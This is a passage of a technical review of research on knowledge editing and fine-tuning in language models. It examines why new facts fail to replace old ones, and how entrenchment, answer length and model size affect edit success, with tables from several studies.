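The best evidence that learning stalls like this comes from Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on novel facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models got at most 6% of these facts right. Training used only questions about single facts, such as which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The test combined two facts by asking which drug targets the genes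 expressed in the embryo.

The table shows results for the biomedical facts after LoRA training on 1,000 facts at once. The last column comes from an intervention that Dai and colleagues call self-patching. It copies the model's internal state for the entity named in the question from one layer to another, then resumes the computation from there.

| Correct answers (%) | Trained questions | Chained questions | Chained, best self-patch |
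|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 99.3 | 12.6 | 40.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 |

The models learned nearly every fact but could seldom combine two of them, and larger models didn't close that gap within the range tested. They did slightly better on these facts, but on the academic ones every model scored between 4.6% and 8.2%, and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one.

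Dai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning stores the facts in early or late layers, while the model combines facts in its middle layers. In separate runs, each teaching only the facts behind one question, they repeated the self-patching after every pass through the data. The set of layer pairs that corrected the answer grew as training went on. In the successful runs, it grew until the model answered correctly without a patch. In the others, it stopped growing before that point, which Dai and colleagues attribute to a loss too small to drive further changes.

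These runs also show that extra training helps with some facts. With LoRA, the models memorised the facts after about 10 passes and eventually answered around 30% of the chained questions correctly, typically about five or six passes later. Stopping at memorisation would have missed these gains. But the models still got most of the questions wrong after 30 passes, so longer training alone does not solve the problem.

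The self-patching scores probably overstate how much is recoverable. A question counts as rescued if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so 1,296 pairs. When Dai and colleagues copied in the state from an unrelated question as a control, that model scored 18.4%, far below the 54.2% from self-patching. But the control always wrote the state into the layer it came from, so it had only 36 chances per question. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason in two steps raised its score from 12.4% to 39.0%, fairly close to the 50.4% from self-patching.

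Changing the training itself gives more convincing evidence. Dai and colleagues added a second loss that pulls the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later one, and they tested the resulting models without any patching. Chained accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5-3B, with smaller gains on two LLaMA models. The new loss did better in all 12 paired comparisons. With it, accuracy kept rising after the models had memorised the facts, while accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning stayed flat, so the models evidently had room to improve when ordinary training was no longer improving them. Even with the new loss, they answered over 80% of the chained questions incorrectly.

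The study used novel facts, so there was no old answer to weaken and it can't show disruption. It also required chaining two facts, which is harder than handling a new wording. It explains how a model can give a new answer perfectly in training and fail to use it elsewhere, but not why the old answer would also be missing.

### Answers of several tokens

During fine-tuning, as in a teacher-forced test, the model predicts each token of the new answer from the correct earlier tokens. When it has to generate the whole answer itself, it might start the new answer and finish with something else, which would count as neither the old answer nor the new one.

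Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested how much the length of the new answer matters. They used MEMIT to install false facts with answers of one to four tokens, 200 facts for each length, and let the models generate freely. LLaMA and Qwen are ordinary models that write from left to right. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in the most certain predictions first.

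| Success on the trained wording (%) | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 98 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| 2 tokens | 95 | 99 | 60 | 88 |
| 3 tokens | 92 | 97 | 33 | 47 |
| 4 tokens | 89 | 95 | 27 | 34 |

Left-to-right models lose little accuracy on longer answers. If each token independently had a 98% chance of being right, a four-token answer would be right 92% of the time, and LLaMA's 89% is close to that. The number of tokens is therefore a real but minor cause of failure in these models, at least on the trained wording. It can hardly explain the failures of Ngugi's baselines, where the new answer was the single word "Google".

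In the diffusion models, edits can fail because training and generation don't match. The edit was optimised with every answer position blank, but after generating the first token, the model works from a partly filled answer. Among LLaDA's failed answers of two to four tokens, 60% to 74% had at least one correct token in the right place. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the edit's optimisation, LLaDA's success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73%. The mismatch therefore caused much of the failure, but left-to-right models don't have it.

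The length of the old answer may matter more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examined a model trained to unlearn facts about invented authors. The model had largely lost the ability to begin its usual reply when asked for an author's full name. But it still gave the right name with high accuracy when the prompt supplied the opening words of that reply, up to the name, so the training had mostly suppressed the sentence around the name.

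An old answer could therefore vanish from a model's replies because the model no longer starts the sentence that would contain it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to models that refuse too often, analyses only the first token of a reply because that token has a lot of influence on the rest. Whether conflicting edits work the same way is untested.

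### Losses that name no replacement

Gradient ascent, the simplest way to unlearn an answer, increases the cross-entropy loss for the old answer. This reverses the signs in the derivation, so the old answer's logit falls by η(1 − P(old | x)) and every other token's logit rises by η times its own probability.

With the probabilities from the worked example, the rival's logit rises by 0.05η and the new answer's by 0.001η. The rival's increase is 50 times larger because the rival was already more likely. Ren's thesis calls this the squeezing effect and reports a guarantee that the most likely of the remaining answers always gains probability in a single training step that updates only the model's last matrix. In the example, reducing the old answer's probability to zero would leave the new one with at most 1%.

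A loss that includes both answers can also fail to install the new one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to widen the gap between the log probabilities of a preferred and a rejected reply. To edit a fact, the new answer could be the preferred reply and the old answer the rejected one. But the gap also widens if both log probabilities fall and the rejected reply's falls more.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens even with one prompt and single-token replies. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on statements to agree or disagree with. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, while other words, including "Yes", became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%,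 while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. In both cases, the two trained answers lost probability to other answers, and long answers, competing examples or a very small model can't explain the result.

Razin and colleagues also derived when to expect this. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's output vector and the final hidden state. The more closely the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens align, the more training lowers the preferred token's probability. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, and they may have little to do with the preferred answer.

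Conflicting edits could be vulnerable to this, since the old and new answers are usually of the same kind, such as two companies or two cities, and probably have similar vectors. But the preferred words in these experiments began with probabilities of 65% to 99%, so they could fall a long way, whereas a new fact starts near zero and has to rise. Adding an ordinary cross-entropy term for the preferred reply reduces the effect, which makes sense because that term rewards the reply's own probability and not just its lead over the rejected reply.

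No factual edit described so far tests this cause. Ngugi's direct baselines were meant to teach the model to answer "Google", and even the unlearning stage of the two-stage method had a target reply, "I am not sure who developed PyTorch."

### Can IA³ install a new answer at all?

IA³ only turns existing activations up or down. It could conceivably turn down whatever produces "Meta AI", while there may be no activation it can turn up to produce "Google". That would cause disruption without replacement and fit the 0% and 100% results from one-stage IA³.

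Ngugi's other results make it unlikely that direct training with IA³ failed because IA³ is limited to rescaling. The same model learned the same fact through two-stage IA³ training, so rescaling can produce the new answer. Direct training with LoRA, which can add new features, failed just as completely as direct training with IA³.

The restriction could still matter for other facts. Phi-3-mini was presumably trained on a lot of text about Google and machine-learning software, so it probably had features connecting the two before the edit. An answer with no such connection to the subject would be a harder test for IA³.

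## Are strongly held facts harder to replace?

Strongly held facts are often harder to replace, but how much harder depends on the editing method and on how "strongly held" is defined. Researchers measure it in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of facts in opposite orders.

### Measures of entrenchment

The prior margin best fits the mechanics of an edit because it is the gap the edit has to close. It depends on the new answer's probability as much as on the old one's. Suppose a model gives the old answer a probability of 60%. If the new answer has a probability of 0.1%, the prior margin is log(600), or 6.4. If the new answer has 6%, the margin is log(10), or 2.3. The first edit has to close a gap almost three times as large, even though the old answer is equally probable in both cases.

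The probability of the old answer is easier to record, but it leaves out the new answer. It also depends on format. A chat model that usually begins its replies with "The capital of France is" will give "Paris" a low probability as the first word, however strongly the fact is held.

Training frequency, the number of times a fact appeared in the training text, is a cause of entrenchment rather than a measure of it. Developers often keep that text private, so researchers use proxies. Ma and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia views of the subject, the number of links the subject has in the database Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths between subject and answer in Wikidata. For most kinds of fact, these proxies had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with what Llama-2-7B-chat could recall. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoided the problem by training their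 own models on an English Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of each person, place and thing. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted a model's accuracy better than page views did.

Human judgement is the loosest measure of how strongly a model holds a fact. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports experiments on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three claims that earlier work had classed as "egregiously false". One was that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet, MakeMake II, in 2024. The study measured belief with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Before any training on the claim, the probe already rated it 94% likely to be true in the smaller model and 85% in the larger. Neither model seems to have represented the claim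 as false, even though people had judged it egregiously so.

### A push of roughly fixed size

Cheng and colleagues make the most detailed case that entrenchment decides whether an edit works. They studied the hypernetwork Doc-to-LoRA and compared the prior margin with what they call the adapter margin:

adapter margin = change in ℓ(new) − change in ℓ(old)

For the new answer to overtake the old one, the adapter margin has to be the larger of the two.

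The hypernetwork was trained on documents that did not contradict what the model already knew. Its training loss rewarded adapters that let the model answer questions about a document without seeing it, and a fairly weak adapter can do that when the model has no competing answer. The hypernetwork was therefore not trained to produce a stronger adapter for a document that gives France a new capital than for one that describes an obscure company. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues expected the adapter margin to be roughly constant and the prior margin to grow with how often the old fact appeared in pretraining. Edits to well-known facts would then fail simply because the adapter was too weak.

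To test this, Cheng and colleagues wrote KID-Bench, a set of 489 questions. Of these, 245 are about invented entities, 50 require the model to combine a new fact with one it already knew, and 194 are about false facts that conflict with what the model already knew. There are 72 of these false facts, each asked about in two or three wordings. Cheng and colleagues sorted them into light, medium and deep by their own judgement of how firmly models hold the true fact. A reply passes if it contains the new answer anywhere. The table gives results for Gemma-2B.

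| Type of question | Example of a document's claim | Plain adapter (%) | Selective Layer Boosting (%) | Conflict-Aware Internalization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (245) | ZephyrTech was founded in 2021 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Light conflict (64) | The 2028 Olympics are in Berlin | 57.8 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Medium conflict (61) | Light travels at 250,000 km/s | 55.7 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Deep conflict (69) | France has moved its capital to Lyon | 46.4 | 60.9 | 71.0 |

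The last two columns show the results after Cheng and colleagues amplified the adapter without further training. Selective Layer Boosting scores each layer by multiplying the sizes (Frobenius norms) of its two LoRA matrices, then multiplies the A matrices in the top quarter of layers by 1.75. Conflict-Aware Internalization first asks the model the question without the adapter. If the model replies with a phrase such as "not sure", the method leaves the adapter unchanged. If the model answers confidently, the method doubles the A matrices in the top third of layers.

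That preliminary check triggers the boost on almost every question, so it matters less than the name suggests. Selective Layer Boosting reached 68.1% on the deep conflicts when its factor was raised from 1.75 to 2.0, so most of the second method's advantage there probably comes from its stronger setting.

Amplification is the paper's best evidence that the adapters' effect was too weak. If the adapters had carried the wrong content, amplifying them should not have produced the right answer. Raising the factor step by step from 1 to 3 increased Gemma's accuracy on the deep conflicts from 46.4% to 76.8%, while accuracy on a sample of 120 novel questions fell only from 99.2% to 96.7%. The choice of layers also mattered. On 30 of the deep questions, Cheng and colleagues got 43% accuracy by boosting the top quarter of layers, 31% with a random quarter, and 23% with the bottom quarter, the same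 as with no boost.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted the 194 conflict questions by the unedited model's log probability for the old answer, averaged over its tokens. With the plain adapter, Gemma gave the new answer to 68% of the questions in the group with the weakest priors and 16% in the group with the strongest. They repeated this on Mistral-7B:

| Average log probability of the old answer | Questions | Plain adapter (%) | Selective Layer Boosting (%) | Conflict-Aware Internalization (%) |
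|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13.9 | 42 | 55 | 71 | 76 |
| −7.2 | 86 | 59 | 70 | 72 |
| −3.4 | 50 | 58 | 78 | 78 |
| −1.7 | 16 | 19 | 44 | 75 |

The stronger method removed the difference between the groups on Mistral but not on Gemma. On Gemma, success in the strongest group rose from 16% to only 47%, while the weakest group reached about 82%.

### How much of the account survives checking?

The three tiers are weak evidence on their own. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 45.6% to 69.1% for light conflicts and from 35.1% to 58.0% for deep ones. If the two tiers were equally hard, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about one time in five. That estimate is too low because it treats rewordings of the same fact as independent questions. Scores also depend heavily on which facts are chosen within a tier. On the 30 deep questions that Cheng and colleagues used for several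 side experiments, the plain adapter scored 23%, half its score on all 69 deep questions.

Sorting by log probability gives a much larger difference on Gemma, where sampling error can't easily explain a fall from 68% to 16%. (The paper calls the groups quartiles, but they were probably unequal on Gemma, as they were on Mistral, because a quarter of 194 questions is 48 or 49, and no number of successes out of 48 or 49 rounds to 68%.) On Mistral, the three weaker groups have similar success rates, and only the strongest group shows a drop. That group has 16 questions, which could come from as few as six facts. Three of the 16 succeeded, which gives an interval of roughly 7% to 43%, so a real drop is likely but its size is very uncertain.

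The log probabilities are also strangely low. For 128 of the 194 questions, Mistral gave the old answer a probability of less than 0.7% per token. Most of these questions cover facts that a 7-billion-parameter model should have learned, like the speed of light or the host of the next Olympics. Mistral may not have learned some of them. For others, it may tend to start its reply with different words, and the measure can't distinguish the two cases. The "strongest prior" group may therefore contain questions that invite a one-word reply as well as facts that the model holds unusually firmly.

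Cheng and colleagues put most weight on a different result. They measured both margins on Gemma for all 194 questions, and the inequality matched the observed winner every time: 85 wins for the new answer, 109 losses and no mismatches. But this is close to true by definition. Because the prior margin is ℓ(old) − ℓ(new) before the edit, subtracting it gives

adapter margin − prior margin = ℓ(new) − ℓ(old), after the edit

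so the test predicts that the new answer will win whenever it has the higher logit. Only a third answer that beat both could have produced a mismatch. Even then, the contest between two logits doesn't settle what the model writes. With the plain adapter, 103 replies to these questions contained the new answer, 18 more than the inequality predicted.

The same measurements contradicted one of the paper's premises, because the adapter margin varied widely between documents, with a standard deviation 1.61 times its mean. Cheng and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim, that the adapter margin does not depend on the fact's prior margin. This is enough for the argument, since an adapter whose margin is unrelated to a fact's strength will still fail more often on strong facts.

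The finding about the model's own probabilities holds up, but the link to training frequency is the weakest part of the argument. Cheng and colleagues state that the prior margin grows with the logarithm of how often a fact appeared in pretraining, but they cite earlier work on superposition (the packing of many features into the same neurons) for this law instead of measuring it. The training data of Gemma and Mistral isn't public, and they list the missing measurement among their limitations. Their closest evidence is a comparison with ordinary word frequency on 142 questions, where the correlation between how common the answer word is and the probability the model assigns it had a magnitude of only about 0.14. Because that comparison counts occurrences of the word rather than the fact, the weak correlation doesn't refute the law, but it doesn't support it either.

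Cheng and colleagues chose the boost settings on KID-Bench itself, which would normally inflate the results. But they then used the same settings on three small outside sets of 30, 40 and 40 questions about well-known facts, where the plain adapter scored 42.5% to 50.0% and Conflict-Aware Internalization scored 67.5% to 77.5%, so tuning explains little of the gain. On 500 questions from CounterFact, the plain adapter already scored 92.8%. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that editing benchmarks favour obscure subjects, and suggests that success rates on CounterFact are a poor guide to how well a method can replace facts like the capital of France.

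The last problem is that the scoring doesn't separate replies that keep the old answer from replies that give neither the old answer nor the new, false one. One control hints that the second kind isn't negligible. With an adapter made from an irrelevant document, such as one about bonsai trees, Gemma gave the old answer to 21 of 30 conflict questions, the false one to 1, and neither to 8. Without any adapter, it gave the old answer to 24. The override account explains why the model would give the old answer instead of the new one, but not why it would give a third answer instead of either.

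### Methods that keep pushing

A hypernetwork predicts once how strong an edit should be, whereas ordinary fine-tuning keeps adjusting, because the gradient on the new answer stays large until that answer becomes probable. A larger prior margin therefore only means more steps. ROME similarly searches for a value vector that makes the new answer likely. With methods like these, entrenchment should matter less on the trained question, provided training runs long enough.

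Some of the results support this. Cheng and colleagues also trained a separate LoRA adapter on each deep-conflict document for 200 steps, and Gemma then gave the new answer to 82.6% of the questions, compared with 46.4% for the plain Doc-to-LoRA adapter. (The paper reports 20 questions, but 82.6% isn't possible with 20. It would fit 57 out of 69.) Mistral averaged 71.5% over three runs, ranging from 60.9% to 85.5%. In one test, a quarter of its adapters overfitted the short documents and produced strings such as "the the the". Training until the model gives the new answer is effective against a strong fact, but it can break the model.

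Sustained training can overwrite a fact even when a larger model strongly prefers the true version. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) started with 20 recent events and kept the 12 for which Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, most clearly preferred the true outcome. They then fine-tuned it on the false version of each. Every resulting model asserted the false version on questions held out from training. A probe still favoured the true version in some of these models but favoured the false version in others. The study left out events for which the model's preference was weaker, so it cannot show whether those facts would have been easier to overwrite.

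The effect of entrenchment is clearer when edits are tested on reworded questions. Ma and colleagues divided CounterFact facts by popularity and edited them with ROME and MEMIT. As popularity rose, success on the wording used for the edit stayed high and declined only slightly, but success on reworded questions fell much further. The table shows how far success on reworded questions fell below the average for the most popular facts on each scale.

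| Measure of popularity | ROME (points) | MEMIT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 14 | 11 |
| Wikidata links of the subject | 21 | 13 |
| Paths between subject and answer | 9 | 7 |

If an edit's effect only partly carries over to other wordings, it may be enough to replace a weak fact but not a strong one. That would explain the pattern, but popular subjects also differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as having many more associated facts, any of which might bring back the old answer. The drops are larger for the number of links than for the number of paths between subject and answer, which suggests that something like this contributes.

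Frequent facts also seem to change less under edits that don't target them. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a general edit that alters the weights along directions in which the training loss curves least. Common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed relatively little. The ranking of relations by frequency was approximate and came from a different model's training data. The result also concerns incidental damage, so it doesn't show that frequent facts are harder to replace deliberately.

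### The old answer or the new one?

A large prior margin can come from a probable old answer or an improbable new one. There is more direct evidence, from older models, that an improbable new answer makes a fact harder to replace. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of three GPT models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, using fine-tuning, LoRA, ROME and MEMIT. In all 12 combinations of model and method, new answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable after it.

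The strength of this relationship varied widely. The correlation was 0.64 for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large and 0.06 for ROME on GPT-J, so the starting probability explained about 41% of the variation in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Part of the correlation is also automatic. If every edit raised the log probability of its new answer by the same amount, the edits would all have worked equally well, but the starting and final values would still correlate perfectly.

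Ge and colleagues mention that they looked early on for the same relationship with the old answer and found nothing significant. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence against the view that the strength of the old answer is what matters. The weak priors in CounterFact may explain the result. If a model holds most of a benchmark's old answers only weakly before editing, any effect of their strength would be hard to detect.

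They also built a set of 198 edits to categories, which separates mild contradictions from severe ones. A mild edit turns a British Shorthair into a kind of dog, which is still an animal, while a severe one turns a cat into a kind of plant. Before editing, all three models assigned lower probabilities to the new answers about broader categories. The correlation between the new answer's improbability before and after editing rose to 0.89 for fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large but fell to −0.02 for MEMIT on GPT-J. The results of the locate-then-edit methods again depended least on the new answer's initial probability, at least in the largest model.

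A rare new answer may also be easier to lose. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, notes that edits erased by later fine-tuning tended to involve unusual words, while edits that only started working after fine-tuning involved common ones. These patterns, like the others in the study, come from reading examples.

### When the edit is in the prompt

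The clearest data on training frequency comes from Gottesman and colleagues, who could count how often each subject and answer appeared together in their models' training text. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model at intervals during six training passes through Wikipedia, using prompts that stated a false answer, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They counted the edit as successful if the model continued with "Rome". For each question, they tried up to 50 false answers of the same type as the true one, all of which appeared with the subject somewhere in the training text.

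Early in training, 58% to 78% of these edits succeeded. After about one pass through the data, strong associations, meaning pairs that had occurred together in at least 100 training steps, had become hard to override. Pairs that had occurred together in 1 to 10 steps stayed easier to override, although the success rate for these edits fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again at the end. Facts that the model had switched between getting right and getting wrong during training were also easier to override.

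Success was also higher when the *new* answer had rarely occurred with the subject. Ge and colleagues' result would suggest the opposite, because a new answer that seldom appears near "France" ought to be less probable and so harder to install. One possible reason is that co-occurrence isn't the same as probability. A model trained on many texts that mention France and Rome together may have learned specifically how they are related, and that Rome is the capital of another country.

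No weights changed in this experiment, so it measures whether the model relies on the prompt or on its memory. When Cheng and colleagues placed the contradicting document in Gemma's prompt, the model gave the new answer to 63.8% of the 130 medium and deep questions. When they also told it to trust the document over what it had learned, it gave the new answer to 99.2%. The instruction cannot have weakened the stored facts. Rigidity in a prompt therefore overstates how hard a fact is to replace, or at least measures a resistance that one more sentence can remove, and an edit to the weights has no equivalent instruction. The result from *LMEnt* is good evidence that frequency makes associations stronger, but it doesn't show how much harder those associations are to overwrite.

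### Do extreme beliefs move more?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that beliefs near 0 or 1 "shift more than beliefs around 0.5". The study used LoRA to train the two Llama-3 models on 40,000 to 80,000 generated documents per false claim. It then applied the probe to 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. Probabilities rose most for statements in the first group that started low, and fell most for negations that started high.

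The related statements are not the facts that the training contradicted. After training on the new dwarf planet, for example, one of them was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. A probe reading near zero on a statement like that is hardly evidence of entrenched knowledge. Shifts in probability will also tend to be larger at the low end whatever the training does, because a statement at 5% has far more room to rise than one at 95%. In addition, training on false claims made the probe worse at telling plain truths from plain falsehoods, which by itself pulls extreme readings towards the middle. But the unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, so this general blurring can't fully explain the pattern.

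The readings on the trained claims are more relevant, although there are only six. For one claim, a set of wrong instructions for baking a cake, the probe's reading rose from 27% to 80% in the smaller model and from 9% to 47% in the larger, which is still slightly on the false side. In log odds, the scale used for prior margins, training shifted the smaller model by 2.4 and the larger by 2.2. These shifts were nearly equal, and the larger model ended lower mainly because it had started lower, as we would expect under the override account. But the shifts were not similar for the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location, where they were 1.3 and 3.2.

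### Learning new facts is a different task

Three other studies seem to show that conflict or familiarity makes learning easier, but none measures how hard it is to displace an old answer.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines how long a false fact lasts once a model has learned it. The researchers wrote five paragraph-long falsehoods, each with several out-of-place keywords, and generated 200 versions of each. They mixed these into the ordinary fine-tuning of PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training without them. The model could still predict the keywords 10,000 training steps later (the abstract reports tens of thousands). It forgot the control paragraphs faster, both those that used the same keywords in a sensible way and those with the words in random order.

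Although the paragraphs contradict common knowledge, this result does not show that they overwrote it. Sun and colleagues scored the keywords with the preceding text supplied, and they did not check whether the model had lost the true answer or even held one. Their explanation for the long memory has little to do with conflict. The weight changes from a false paragraph were almost unrelated to those from ordinary fine-tuning (a cosine similarity of 0.003, compared with 0.88 between two successive blocks of the same falsehood), so the later training was unlikely to undo them. A fact that is hard to install can still last well if later training does not counteract it.

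The second study is closer to real updating. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued pretraining three models, with 1, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the latest revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. They asked ten questions about each entity after every pass and counted it as learned once its average score reached 60%. Entities that were frequent in the original training data reached this threshold and then fell below it, often repeatedly, while most rare ones never reached it. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that a model learns facts mainly about entities that were already common in its training data.

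The 60% line exaggerates the gap between frequent and rare entities. Rare entities improved about as much as frequent ones, but they started roughly 16 points further from the line, so fewer of them crossed it. At the best checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 49% to 56% for frequent entities and from 33% to 42% for rare ones. The gains were 12 and 11 points in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 3 points each in the 8-billion-parameter model. A revised page also mostly adds to or refreshes what a model knows about someone. Some revisions replace an old answer, but the study doesn't score those separately, so it can't show whether facts about frequent entities resist replacement.

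The third study is only about adding facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. The model learned terms with latent knowledge after 2.9 training passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. By the twentieth pass, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. In a statistical model that also accounted for how common the terms and codes were, terms with latent knowledge were about 2.6 or 2.7 times as likely to be learned at any given point.

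Here the model already has latent knowledge of the answer being taught, which shrinks the gap the edit has to close. This result agrees with Ge and colleagues and doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. In a conflicting edit, the model's latent knowledge is usually of the old answer, so it would work against the edit.

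## Do small models fail more often than large ones?

There is no good evidence that small models are worse than large ones at learning a fact that contradicts an old one. Researchers have installed contradictory answers in models with as few as 31 million parameters. Small models do lose more of their other abilities under some editing methods, but that is different from failing to learn the new fact. Most comparisons across sizes also change several other things besides size.

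### Two opposing intuitions

One intuition is that a small model has less room. It has fewer dimensions for its facts, so more of them have to share partly overlapping directions (superposition). Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how this overlap affects a series of ROME edits. Let kᵢ and vᵢ be the key and value of the i-th edit, and let Wᵢ₋₁ be the matrix just before that edit. After n edits, the matrix's output for some other key k has changed by

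Σᵢ p(kᵢ, k) (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), where p(kᵢ, k) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Each edit affects another fact in proportion to p, the overlap between the two facts' keys. p is zero when the keys are at right angles (after a rescaling based on C) and one when they are identical. Hu and colleagues measured p in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and found that keys overlapped less in larger models. Edits to a small model should therefore interfere more with other facts and with each other.

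But the formula doesn't explain why a single edit would fail. For the edited key, p equals one at any model size, so the matrix returns exactly the value the edit specified. Overlap predicts damage to other facts and trouble with large numbers of edits.

The other intuition is that small models should be easier to edit because large models encode common facts more strongly. Large models usually learn more from the same text, so an edit has to overcome a larger prior margin.

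Both intuitions could be right. In a small model, an edit might easily dislodge the old answer, but interference might then prevent the new answer from replacing it, which would look like disruption without replacement. In a large model, the old answer might survive the edit. Size would then affect how edits fail more than how often. This is speculation, because testing it requires separate counts of old, new and rival answers at each size, and none of the comparisons below reports all three.

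### Edits to very small models

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact at four model sizes. In the table, an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the model preferred the right answer for similar subjects before and after the edit.

| Model | Passes, trained wording (%) | Passes, reworded (%) | New answer's average lead, reworded (points) | Similar subjects (%) |
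|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 56.9 | 74.9 → about 72 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 99.9 | 96.3 | 60.4 | 75.7 → 73.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 78.1 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 99.9 | 99.1 | 74.1 | 83.0 → 78.9 |

The pass rates are almost identical across the three GPT-2 models, and the smallest model lost no more accuracy on similar subjects than the largest. The new answer's lead on reworded prompts grows with model size, so edits to the larger models seem to carry over somewhat better. But these results show no sign of a minimum size below which edits stop working.

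The lenient pass mark matters little on the trained wording, where the new answer led by an average of 98 percentage points in GPT-2 Large. A bigger problem is that these models only weakly preferred the true answers before any edit. GPT-2 Medium preferred the false answer in 25.0% of the records, and the true answer's average lead was only 3.3 percentage points. For GPT-J, the figures were 16.3% and 7.2 points. Many of the false answers therefore didn't contradict anything the model reliably said. The results show that a direct edit can install a false answer in a very small model, but they are weak evidence about whether it can replace a firmly held answer.

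Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, avoided this problem by creating the old knowledge themselves. They trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial facts made of arbitrary tokens. The facts covered 120,000 subjects with six relations each, and every answer was one of 400 possibilities. Each fact appeared 460 times in training, and the model learned about 95% of them, which Iofinova and Alistarh intended to be close to its capacity.

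They then tried to change the answer for one fact the model had learned. Full fine-tuning on a mix of the new fact and unrelated old ones succeeded, as did rank-32 LoRA, and the model kept most of its other knowledge. ROME failed about 5% of the time. Changing ten facts to ten different answers required a LoRA rank of at least 64.

These fully conflicting edits nearly always worked, even in a tiny model with little spare capacity. But Iofinova and Alistarh chose the best training settings for each experiment, and their sentences follow a very simple artificial grammar, so the results don't show how well edits would work across the varied wordings of ordinary language. The edits also spread unevenly to related facts. When one relation fully determined another, changing the first usually changed the second (90% of the time with ROME). But when a fact followed from two others, as a person's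 city might follow from their employer and the employer's location, changing the employer almost never changed the city.

### Synthetic documents across model sizes

The most direct evidence on size comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world in which a false fact is true. A language model used this description to list types of documents that might mention the fact, then planned, wrote and revised the documents. The researchers then trained other models on these documents as if they were ordinary text. They usually used 40,000 documents per fact (range 10,000 to 80,000) and made one pass through them.

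The 12 false facts tested fell into three groups of four. The first group covered events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway in place of the real $500 billion Stargate project. The second covered earlier events, such as twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup, although in fact Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The third contained "egregiously false" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

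Four tests measured whether a model had adopted the false fact:

- multiple-choice questions about its details
- multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the false version
- open questions, with another model judging which version the reply was closer to
- a direct request to decide which of two full descriptions, one true and one false, was more likely to be correct

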